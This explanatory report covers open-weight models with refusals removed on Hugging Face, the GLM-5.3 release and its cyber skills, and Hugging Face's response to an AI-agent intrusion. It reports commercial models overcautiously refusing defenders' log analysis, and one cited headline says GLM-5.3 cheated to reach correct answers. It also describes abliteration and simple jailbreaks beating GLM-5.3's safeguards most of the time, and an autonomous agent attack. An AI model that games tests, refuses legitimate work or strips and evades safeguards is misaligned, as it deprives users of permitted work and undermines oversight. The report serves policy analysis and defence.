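Wollschläger and colleagues defended publishing their method partly because it requires access to a model's weights, which they said made it more useful for defence than for attacking deployed systems. That argument works well for closed models but offers little reassurance about open-weight ones. Their stronger argument is that developers need to understand how refusal fails to build sturdier safeguards. Joad and colleagues also acknowledged that others could misuse their analysis, and said they had limited the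 risk by using existing public datasets and adding no new harmful content.

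## The spread of modified models on Hugging Face

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 modified models uploaded to Hugging Face by March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. After software automated the modification work in late 2025, the number of new modified models, excluding copies, rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

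Abliterated models are easy to find. People download them from Hugging Face and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of the models in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that such software was available on "kind of the black market". WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, pointed out that neither site is a black market.

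### How 10a Labs counted

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, so testing them all is impractical. 10a Labs relied instead on what uploaders write about their models. It searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files and description. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then sorted the repositories into categories and rejected 30.3% as irrelevant.

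The remaining 12,360 repositories appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026. Besides the originals and copies, they include 547 merges, which blend a modified model with other models, and 178 harmful training datasets. 10a Labs counted a model as an original if someone had deliberately removed its safeguards, whether by abliteration or fine-tuning.

The sorting is the weakest step because the classifier's error rate is unknown. 10a Labs ran it once and did not compare its decisions with human judgments. The company also did not report testing whether the models would answer harmful requests. The totals count repositories, so the same weights are counted twice if two accounts upload them.

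### Many producers and a few copiers

A compressed copy stores each of a model's parameters less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but about 4 GB at 4 bits. The answers get slightly worse, but the model fits on a laptop. The copy is complete, so it works even if the original no longer exists.

Each original had 2.4 copies on average, but the number varied widely. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one popular producer's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two copies each.

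10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had removed refusals from a model and published the result, and at least 1,011 that had published copies of such models. Only 24% of the first group had also published copies, and 61% had published just one modified model of their own. Copying was much more concentrated than production. Three accounts published 52% of all copies, and the largest of them published 36%.

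The largest copier takes requests from the public and has automated part of the work. The second chose models whose descriptions mentioned missing safeguards. The third has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and modified ones are a small part of that total. It also describes itself as part of the largest copier's team, so the three accounts may be only two independent operations.

This kind of copying happens across Hugging Face, not only with modified models. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads on the site. One of those groups is also among the five largest copiers of modified models.

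### Production after automation

Before November 2025, removing refusals by abliteration took a working knowledge of a model's internals. Software then automated the process. In its first month, the software accounted for 132 new originals, or 55.5% of the total, and in early 2026 its share was 54%. The number of producers had taken 22 months to reach roughly 640, then grew to over 1,055 in the next four and a half months.

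Many of the newcomers published more than one model. Just under half of the people who used the software published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning. One account modified models from 72 families in 79 days.

Automation probably does not explain the whole increase. If the software made about 55% of the 338 originals a month, roughly 150 a month came from other methods or from uploaders who did not state their method, which is still well above the earlier rate of 89. Some of those 150 may also have come from the software, since 21% of all originals carry no sign of how they were made. Developers were also releasing more capable open-weight models during this period, which gave people more reason to modify them.

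*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tracked uploads of modified models until September 2025. The journal version linked a recent slowdown in growth to a shortage of notable new models to modify. If this explanation is right, the supply of new models limited production until late 2025, and automation then raised output from the models available.

Abliteration has also become more common relative to fine-tuning. In July 2025, fine-tuned models outnumbered abliterated ones by about three to one. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,620 models that people had trained or fine-tuned on data without refusals or with harmful content, and 548 abliterated ones. 10a Labs does not give a full breakdown, but its figures imply that abliteration produced at least about 40% of the originals in its study, and more than half of the recent ones. This weakens the 2024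 argument about marginal risk, because far more people removed refusals once a method easier than fine-tuning was available.

### Which models people modify

In the 10a Labs study, 38% of the repositories were based on models from Chinese companies and 57% on models from Western companies. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of the rise comes from Alibaba's Qwen family, which accounts for 80% of the Chinese-origin repositories. Meta's Llama accounts for about half of the Western-origin ones.

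10a Labs attributes the rise to availability, and wider trends support this. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked all new models derived, for any purpose, from about 1,500 leading open-weight language models. The share derived from Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Modified models have followed this general move toward Chinese models and, if anything, lag behind it. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because *The ATOM Report* left out compressed copies. Still, the comparison is no evidence that people choose Chinese models because their refusals are easier to remove.

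Most modified models are small. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the 10a Labs entries, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's data was 8.1 billion, which is small enough to run on a good gaming graphics card. People also modify the largest models. By November 2026, Hugging Face hosted several edited versions of GLM-5.3, a much larger model from August 2026.

### Why the totals differ

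Four counts of modified models on Hugging Face range from about 6,500 to more than 12,000, and later counts are not always higher. The counts differ mainly in which models they include.

Lin and colleagues arrived at the figure of 11,598 by following the links between models. They collected 17,104 models that might lack safeguards, recorded which models and datasets each one derived from, and labelled 1,218 models as having safeguards and 1,218 as lacking them. A neural network used these labels and links to classify the rest. This method can identify a modified model whose description doesn't mention safeguards, such as one trained on a dataset stripped of refusals. In tests on the labelled models, about 99% of those the network marked as lacking safeguards did lack them.

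However, Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. The most downloaded entry on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is the base version of Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral AI released without training it to refuse. Their average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million downloads in total, and seven original releases from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI account for around 40% of these. The total is therefore a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

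Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by searching for terms in their names, tags and descriptions. One term was "roleplay", so the count includes models made for fiction or companionship, which may still refuse harmful requests. The study left out models that do not generate text.

The lowest total comes from a press report. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. This count misses modified models without such tags and any that were no longer online.

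| Count | Data up to | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any; copies and merges |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models that match search terms, including role-play models; copies |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and 178 datasets published since January 2024 |
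| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with certain tags |

Compressed copies make up about 75% of the models that Lin and colleagues found and 66% of the 10a Labs repositories, the two counts that separate them out. Excluding copies leaves roughly 2,900 models in the first count and about 4,000, including merges, in the second. Most of the 6,000 abliterated models that Michigan Public reported for May 2026 were probably also copies, because 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals of every kind two months earlier.

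The number of originals is therefore the better measure of how often people remove refusals, while the larger totals better indicate how easily someone can find a modified model that runs on their computer. Even the largest total is well under 1% of the models on Hugging Face.

### Whether the models comply

Models labeled as having no refusals may still refuse, so two of the studies tested samples of them. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. In the journal version, published in October 2025, the revised figures are 80.0% and 19.2%. An AI judged whether the models had complied, and it almost always agreed with Sokhansanj on a set of 300 answers.

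Sokhansanj chose the 20 models to favour large and recent ones and to cover as many families as possible, so the average may not hold for the small models that most people download. The results also varied. One unmodified model complied with 39% of the requests, twice the average for its group.

Lin and colleagues tested 12 models made by each method, along with the models they came from, on 55 harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised the share of requests answered without a recognisable refusal from 20.6% to 77.6%, and abliteration raised it from 12.5% to 68.0%. The increases were almost the same, at about 57 and 56 percentage points. Compression made little difference to how often a model complied.

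Modified models thus still decline some requests, but they answer most of the requests an unmodified model would refuse. Neither study checked whether the answers would work.

### Applications built on modified models

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that include a modified model, recommend one or use one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. The company classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because they were meant for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on missing safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous because people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes.

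The 25% figure is uncertain. Lin and colleagues found 229 such applications in 2025 and judged only 14, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for adult or offensive role-play and storytelling, including one that imitates Adolf Hitler, and most of the others appeared to have harmless purposes. Two security professionals read each application's files and had to agree on the result, whereas 10a Labs did not check its classifications against human judgments. 10a Labs also searched more widely, using terms for kinds of application as well as model names, so it may have found more of the malicious ones. The malicious share may have risen between the two studies, but they cannot establish that.

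Most of the applications appear to be small projects. Together they had about 11,600 GitHub stars, an average of around seven each. Users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. Cybersecurity tools are hard to judge from a description because the same program can help a company test its own defences or help an attacker break into its network.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before automation increased the supply of modified models. 10a Labs links the rise to a popular program for running models on personal computers, which has its own catalogue of ready-to-use models. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that program, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of modified models in the catalogue is used in 30% of the applications. Programmers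 seem to use whichever modified model is easiest to install, so thousands more uploads may make little difference to them.

### What downloads and counts cannot show

Sokhansanj recorded about 43 million downloads of modified models up to September 2025. By then, a single unmodified model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million. Downloads can outnumber users because someone who runs a model on a rented server may download it again each time, and Hugging Face does not publish the number of different users.

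Automated systems inflate the download figures further. Longpre and colleagues found that some software keeps downloading old models for routine testing without anyone using them. To correct for this, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Lambert and Brand point out that download figures can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to any number of customers.

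Download counts also leave the importance of compressed copies unclear. According to the journal version of Sokhansanj's study, compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which would suggest that few people use them. But the study inferred compression from labels and counted unlabeled models as uncompressed. It also found that 21.5% of all downloads came from one account, which 10a Labs identified as the largest maker of compressed copies. These figures are hard to reconcile if that account mostly publishes compressed models, so the 10.1% is probably too low.

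WYSU notes that developers cannot monitor their modified models after download, because the models run on people's own computers and do not need the internet. Researchers can see which models are available and sometimes what people build with them, but they usually cannot see the conversations.

Uploaders' descriptions give some idea of how the models are meant to be used. Of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues identified, uploaders advertised 3,446 for role-play on erotic, dark or similar themes and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. The most common description was a general promise of unrestricted answers. The descriptions are only uploaders' claims, and a model with a harmless description can answer a harmful request just as well.

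There is also direct evidence that some people want models without safeguards for crime. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on three underground forums that referred to such models. About 20 promoted applications, including tools for writing malicious code, and in others experienced users taught newcomers to build their own. The listings don't show whether any attack succeeded because of these models.

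None of these studies measures harm. To estimate it, researchers would need to trace incidents to particular models and ask whether the offender could have done the same with a jailbroken model, a search engine or a model that never learned to refuse. The rise from 89 to 338 originals a month shows that access has become easier, but the marginal risk remains unknown.

10a Labs also did not count models on the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee, in private repositories or in files that people share directly. GitHub shows at most 1,000 results per search, which probably hid some applications in languages other than English. These gaps make the counts too low, though classifier errors could have skewed them in either direction.

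### Why deleting an original does little

If Hugging Face deletes the original upload of a modified model, copies on other accounts still work because they are separate files. These copies are often in several formats, and a popular producer's model may have nine or more of them. Software now automates abliteration, so someone can also quickly make a replacement from the unmodified model.

Lin and colleagues searched five smaller hosting platforms and found copies of 3,826 of the models in their study, about 33%, on at least one of them. Each platform decides for itself what to remove. Hugging Face had labeled only 16.5% of the models in the study with a warning that the content was not for all audiences, and those models were still on the site.

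10a Labs argues that the supply is most concentrated among the large copiers. Removing one of the 1,055 producers usually affects a single original, but action against the three largest copiers would affect more than half of the compressed copies. Compressed copies suit ordinary computers, so losing them would matter most to people who lack the hardware or skill to use an original.

The effect might not last. Compressing a model is routine and requires no knowledge of how to remove refusals, and about a thousand other accounts already do it for modified models. Some could expand to meet the demand. Acting against whole accounts would also remove legitimate work, since models that nobody has stripped of refusals make up about 20% of the largest copier's output and most of the third-largest's. Hugging Face could avoid this by removing only the modified models, but it would then have to identify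 thousands of them reliably.

The second-largest copier, which had made 936 copies (11% of the total), disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies of that account's models remain elsewhere but does not say how many. The disappearance may already be testing the argument, and a new count could show how many of the 936 are still available from other accounts and how quickly anyone replaced the rest.

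## The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights until 28 August, citing the model's skill at attacking software. In later tests, it performed close to the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations since April. Within about a month of the release, people were sharing versions of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed.

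### The announcement

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability, for example to run the attacker's own program on someone else's computer. Security teams write exploits too, because a working one proves that a flaw is real and worth repairing.

Z.ai published scores for both skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, sets them beside those of rival models:

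| Model | Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | Building exploits (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | not given | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | not given | 24.4% |

Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview. In a Reuters report on the day of the announcement, Baptista and Chen describe it as a version of Claude Fable 5 that lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at building exploits. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

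Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and extended the post-training, which included rewards for finding security flaws in practice environments. The model's ability to build exploits then rose further than the company had intended, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. Post-training gives models refusals that are easy to remove, but here it also added a great deal of skill, most of which would probably remain after the refusals were removed.

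Z.ai said it would use the delay to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that in the meantime only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that the groups that tested the model with Z.ai included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Venustech. They confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. More than 1,000 were serious, though press accounts differ on whether that number includes flaws of medium severity.

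Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which had written risk guidelines with Z.ai, told Reuters that this was, to the best of Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. On 17 August, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

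### Safeguards that stayed on Z.ai's servers

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added three safeguards: screening risky requests, monitoring the model while it worked, and training it to reject malicious tasks. The company also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users through what it called a trusted access programme.

The trained refusals are the only safeguard included in the download, so someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately does not have to apply for trusted access to its sensitive functions. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

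The licence does little to fill the gap. It lets anyone run the model locally, fine-tune it and use it commercially, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report on the release by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service must undergo a safety review. The review could improve a large cloud company's practices, but it does not apply to the individuals and small groups who produce most modified models, and criminals would ignore the licence anyway.

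During the two weeks, Z.ai also released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a version with 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model. Flash came with an MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. The delay therefore applied only to the full model.

Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reported on 30 September, 33 days after the release, that versions without the safeguards were already circulating online. This is a weak source because it is an AI-written summary of another outlet's article, but the report is consistent with the edited copies on Hugging Face in November.

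### The American assessments

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, cites this finding. The report examines whether the model could build exploits on its own, from start to finish, and whether its safeguards would stop an attacker from making it do so.

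GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%). Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits without human help, succeeded in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two rates by about 2.3 percentage points, so the 1.5-point gap is too small to show that either model is better.

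An attacker can try many times and needs only one working exploit, so both success rates matter even though they look low. The attempts are also cheap. According to Le Fil IA, Anthropic found that the Flash version had built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

GLM-5.3 also scored close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code on web pages. The model is given a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The two organisations ran the test slightly differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

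A model can earn many of these partial credits without completing an attack. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32% in a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes in July, but it did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The most capable closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws. The 50 complete exploits in Anthropic's tests are therefore a bigger change than the difference in ExploitBench scores suggests.

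Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. A version with its refusals removed also carried out the kinds of task that safeguards are supposed to block. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers come to see open-weight ones as dangerous. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a post by a software engineer, points out this financial motive but agrees with the company's warning. Tests by others also support Anthropic's conclusions about the model's abilities. The security company Irregular gave the official release 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed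 the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, with filters and monitoring around it, while anyone can run GLM-5.3 without them. The comparison of safeguards fairly reflects what an attacker would face in each case, but it does not show that Anthropic is better at training a model to refuse. To test that, the researchers would have had to turn off Claude's filters too.

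*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the official GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 tasks in Irregular's tests. If the released model will already carry out a staged attack on a simulated network, removing its refusals changes little for that kind of work. Abliteration matters more for requests with an openly criminal purpose, which models are more likely to refuse. Much of GLM-5.3's marginal risk in hacking therefore seems to come from the original release, and less from the modified versions.

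Tests of this kind may also overstate the model's ability to discover new flaws. When Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them, memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. The model could compare the altered program with the original it remembered, which would not help with a flaw that had been there from the start. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this affects the absolute scores more than the ranking. Memorisation matters less for building exploits, where the tester often tells the model about the flaw beforehand.

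### Why tests by prompting give a lower bound

CAISI called its July results on GLM-5.2 a lower bound on misuse because it had tested only prompting. It gave each model 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, using whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks was most effective on that model. Even the most effective jailbreak for GLM-5.2 tended to make its answers less detailed.

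CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, as an attacker might, but tested no abliterated versions. Someone with the weights can use whichever method works best:

success with the weights = the highest of (prompting, fine-tuning, representation editing)

Testing a model with prompts alone gives a lower bound on the share of malicious requests it can be made to answer, because editing the model may work better. Suppose the best jailbreak gets answers to 10% of malicious requests and an edited copy answers 80%. A prompting test would give a figure of 10%, but someone running the model at home could use the edited copy and get answers to 80%.

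Testing a model with jailbreaks can also make it look safer than it is. Jailbreaks often wrap a request in a long and strange story, which may be why the answers in CAISI's tests became less detailed. A person using an edited model can ask the question directly, without such a story.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's range of 64% to 100%. An attacker who can also edit the weights could raise a rate of 64%, but not one of 100%. These rates measure whether a model complies, not how capable it is, so evaluators have to combine them with tests of ability. Those tests can also give scores that are too low if the model refuses some of the tasks. To address this, CAISI switched off closed models' system-level safeguards before testing their abilities, but it left every model's trained refusals active.

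### How far open models trail closed ones

Shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models matched the cyber capabilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

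The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each call for a specific skill, such as working out what a compiled program does. Some would suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and others would challenge a specialist with more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as two closed models from February. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. The attack on the main network takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

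AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The networks also have no one defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models were also cheaper, with a full-length attempt on a network costing about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled.

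AISI describes the gap as preparation time. While only closed models have a dangerous skill, their owners can watch for abuse and give defenders access first. Once an open-weight model catches up, those controls no longer cover everyone with access to the skill. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances AISI had observed, and AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would soon match them.

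GLM-5.3 largely matched Mythos Preview on exploits. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, a lag of a little under five months, which is within AISI's range. The lag may be longer for attacks with many steps, because Irregular traces the kind of progress it saw in staged attacks back to GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. The leading closed models had also improved by August, as shown by the 78.0% for Mythos 5 in Z.ai's own table.

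### The argument that little happened

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued in a post called "The cyber risk discourse is broken" that events had shown the warnings to be exaggerated. He later quoted the post's main passage and reconsidered it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

In the first post, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that had made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous. More than a month after the release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also said that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. In Lambert's view, a leak would have accelerated the existing rise in attacks without causing a sudden jump in risk. People who warned about open-weight models had in effect made a testable prediction, and Lambert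 expected events to prove it wrong.

September was quiet, which is evidence against the most dramatic warnings. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. If that meant widespread failures of essential services within days or weeks, they should have appeared in September.

The month is much weaker evidence about slower damage. Attackers need time to learn a new tool, choose a target and break in. Victims may not notice an attack for months, and some never report it. A downloaded model also runs on the attacker's own machines and leaves no records with Z.ai, so investigators may be unable to tell which model, if any, the attacker used. Even if GLM-5.3 had caused several attacks, there would be little public evidence of it.

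Five weeks without traceable harm is only weak evidence that the release will not lead to serious harm. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that the release will lead to serious harm within a year. Suppose also that the chance of finding nothing traceable in the first five weeks is 70% if serious harm will occur within the year and 95% if it will not. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of serious harm from 50% to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%. These inputs are only rough illustrations, but the drop stays small unless serious attacks would nearly always become public within weeks.

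Another explanation for the quiet is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to set up such a site and get people to visit it. Stealing something valuable without being caught takes further work. Irregular's results suggest that better models may eventually do more of these steps, but in 2026 the steps still slow attackers down.

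### Black October

The quiet ended in late October, when people began to speak of "Black October" after a series of critical vulnerability disclosures. One set of vulnerabilities affected PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and could let an attacker run code on a site's server. Another affected GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to such incidents were under strain.

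In a second post the next day, Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word for a costly period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software. He also said that he is not a cybersecurity expert.

These events make the claim that little had changed seem outdated, but they do not show that GLM-5.3 was responsible. Disclosures are reports of flaws, often made so that others can repair them, and they would rise suddenly if defenders had started using capable models, open or closed, to search their own code. Lambert gives the Binance case little weight because thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges were common long before these models existed. Nobody can separate the effect of one model from that of the others without knowing which tools the thieves and the people who found the flaws used.

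Attackers were already using open models before GLM-5.3 was available to download. In the week of the announcement, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The release therefore improved a tool that some attackers already had, which is closer to the acceleration Lambert described than to a new danger. Acceleration can still do great damage if it speeds up attackers more than defenders.

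Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, had argued in July that defenders would gain more than attackers because they are far more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe noted that attackers had not transformed their operations with AI, even though tools for deceiving people had been available for several years. GLM-5.3's predecessor had already helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in. But defenders have to patch every affected machine, because a single unpatched one is enough for an attacker. Saxe also acknowledged that attackers could make open-weight models more useful than closed ones by removing their safety training and fine-tuning them for attacks.

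### What two weeks could achieve

The delay gave software makers a little more time to fix flaws before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Z.ai said on the day of the announcement that its models had already found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, so its partners could spend the two weeks fixing them. The announcement also gave everyone else a date to prepare for.

Two weeks is very little time for this work, however. It added between 7% and 12% to the preparation time that AISI had measured. Most of the head start came from Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, which trusted defenders used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the months before open-weight models caught up. According to jyn.dev, models can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and the hard part is getting the fixes onto the machines that need them.

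The delay could also have allowed time for independent checks. Moonshot had left 11 days between announcing Kimi K3 and the planned release of its weights, and the British and American institutes published their joint assessment within that period. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 20 days after the weights, too late to support an argument for a longer delay. Z.ai's selected partners tested the model beforehand, but the company announced an approximate release date before they finished. This suggests that it saw the tests as preparation for the release and did not expect the results to determine whether it went ahead.

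If the decision to release had still been open, the safeguard results would have been a good reason to wait. Attackers could get past the protections most of the time with simple techniques, and testers could have found these weaknesses in August. But better refusals would have helped only against people who use the model as released, since others could still edit the weights.

Some people conclude that governments should stop trying to keep such models away from attackers. Lawfare argued in July that governments should prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and concentrate on securing their own and private systems. This is the only option left for GLM-5.3, because no one can recall the weights. It is less obviously right for the next model, because its developer can still delay publication until more of the repairs are in place. The developer would also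 have to hold back the smaller versions, which Z.ai did not do with Flash.

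## Hosting, selling and defending with models that do not refuse

Security teams often need an AI model to work with material that attackers use, and commercial models sometimes refuse. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026 while investigating an attack on its own systems. At the end of August, a US start-up began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with many of its refusals removed, mainly for security testing. In October, Hugging Face took down one modified model advertised for cyberattacks but left similar ones on its site.

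### The July attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an AI agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish. Fortune (2026) described it as apparently one of the first real attacks of this kind. In earlier attacks, AI had only helped with individual tasks such as writing phishing emails, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

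The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's automatic dataset processing to run code on one of the company's machines. The agents then stole credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models.

Staff used language models to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys, and work out what the agents had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Using their own servers also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

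The incident shows that overcautious safeguards can delay defenders in an emergency, and that a capable open-weight model is useful to have. It does not show that defenders need abliteration, because Hugging Face used the official GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact. That model was unlikely to refuse, since analysing a log is very different from making an openly malicious request.

System-level filters, rather than trained refusals, may have stopped the commercial models. Hugging Face blamed the providers' "safety guardrails", which could mean filters outside the models themselves. GLM-5.2 may have succeeded simply because Hugging Face ran it without such filters.

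Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Both might submit the same log, and a filter that receives only the text has to treat them alike. Distinguishing them requires information about the customer, which is why Anthropic offers its most capable cybersecurity model only to vetted organisations. Such a programme helps in an emergency only if the organisation has already joined, and the investigators still have to send their data to another company.

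Other customers have had similar trouble with excessive refusals. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) attributes them to the strong safeguards that Anthropic and other developers of closed models use to prevent misuse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it declined harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

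Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and vet it before anything goes wrong. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The advice is hard for small organisations to follow, because GLM-5.2 takes up 1.5 terabytes. One reader asked in a comment on the disclosure whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be enough for those without the hardware to run GLM-5.2.

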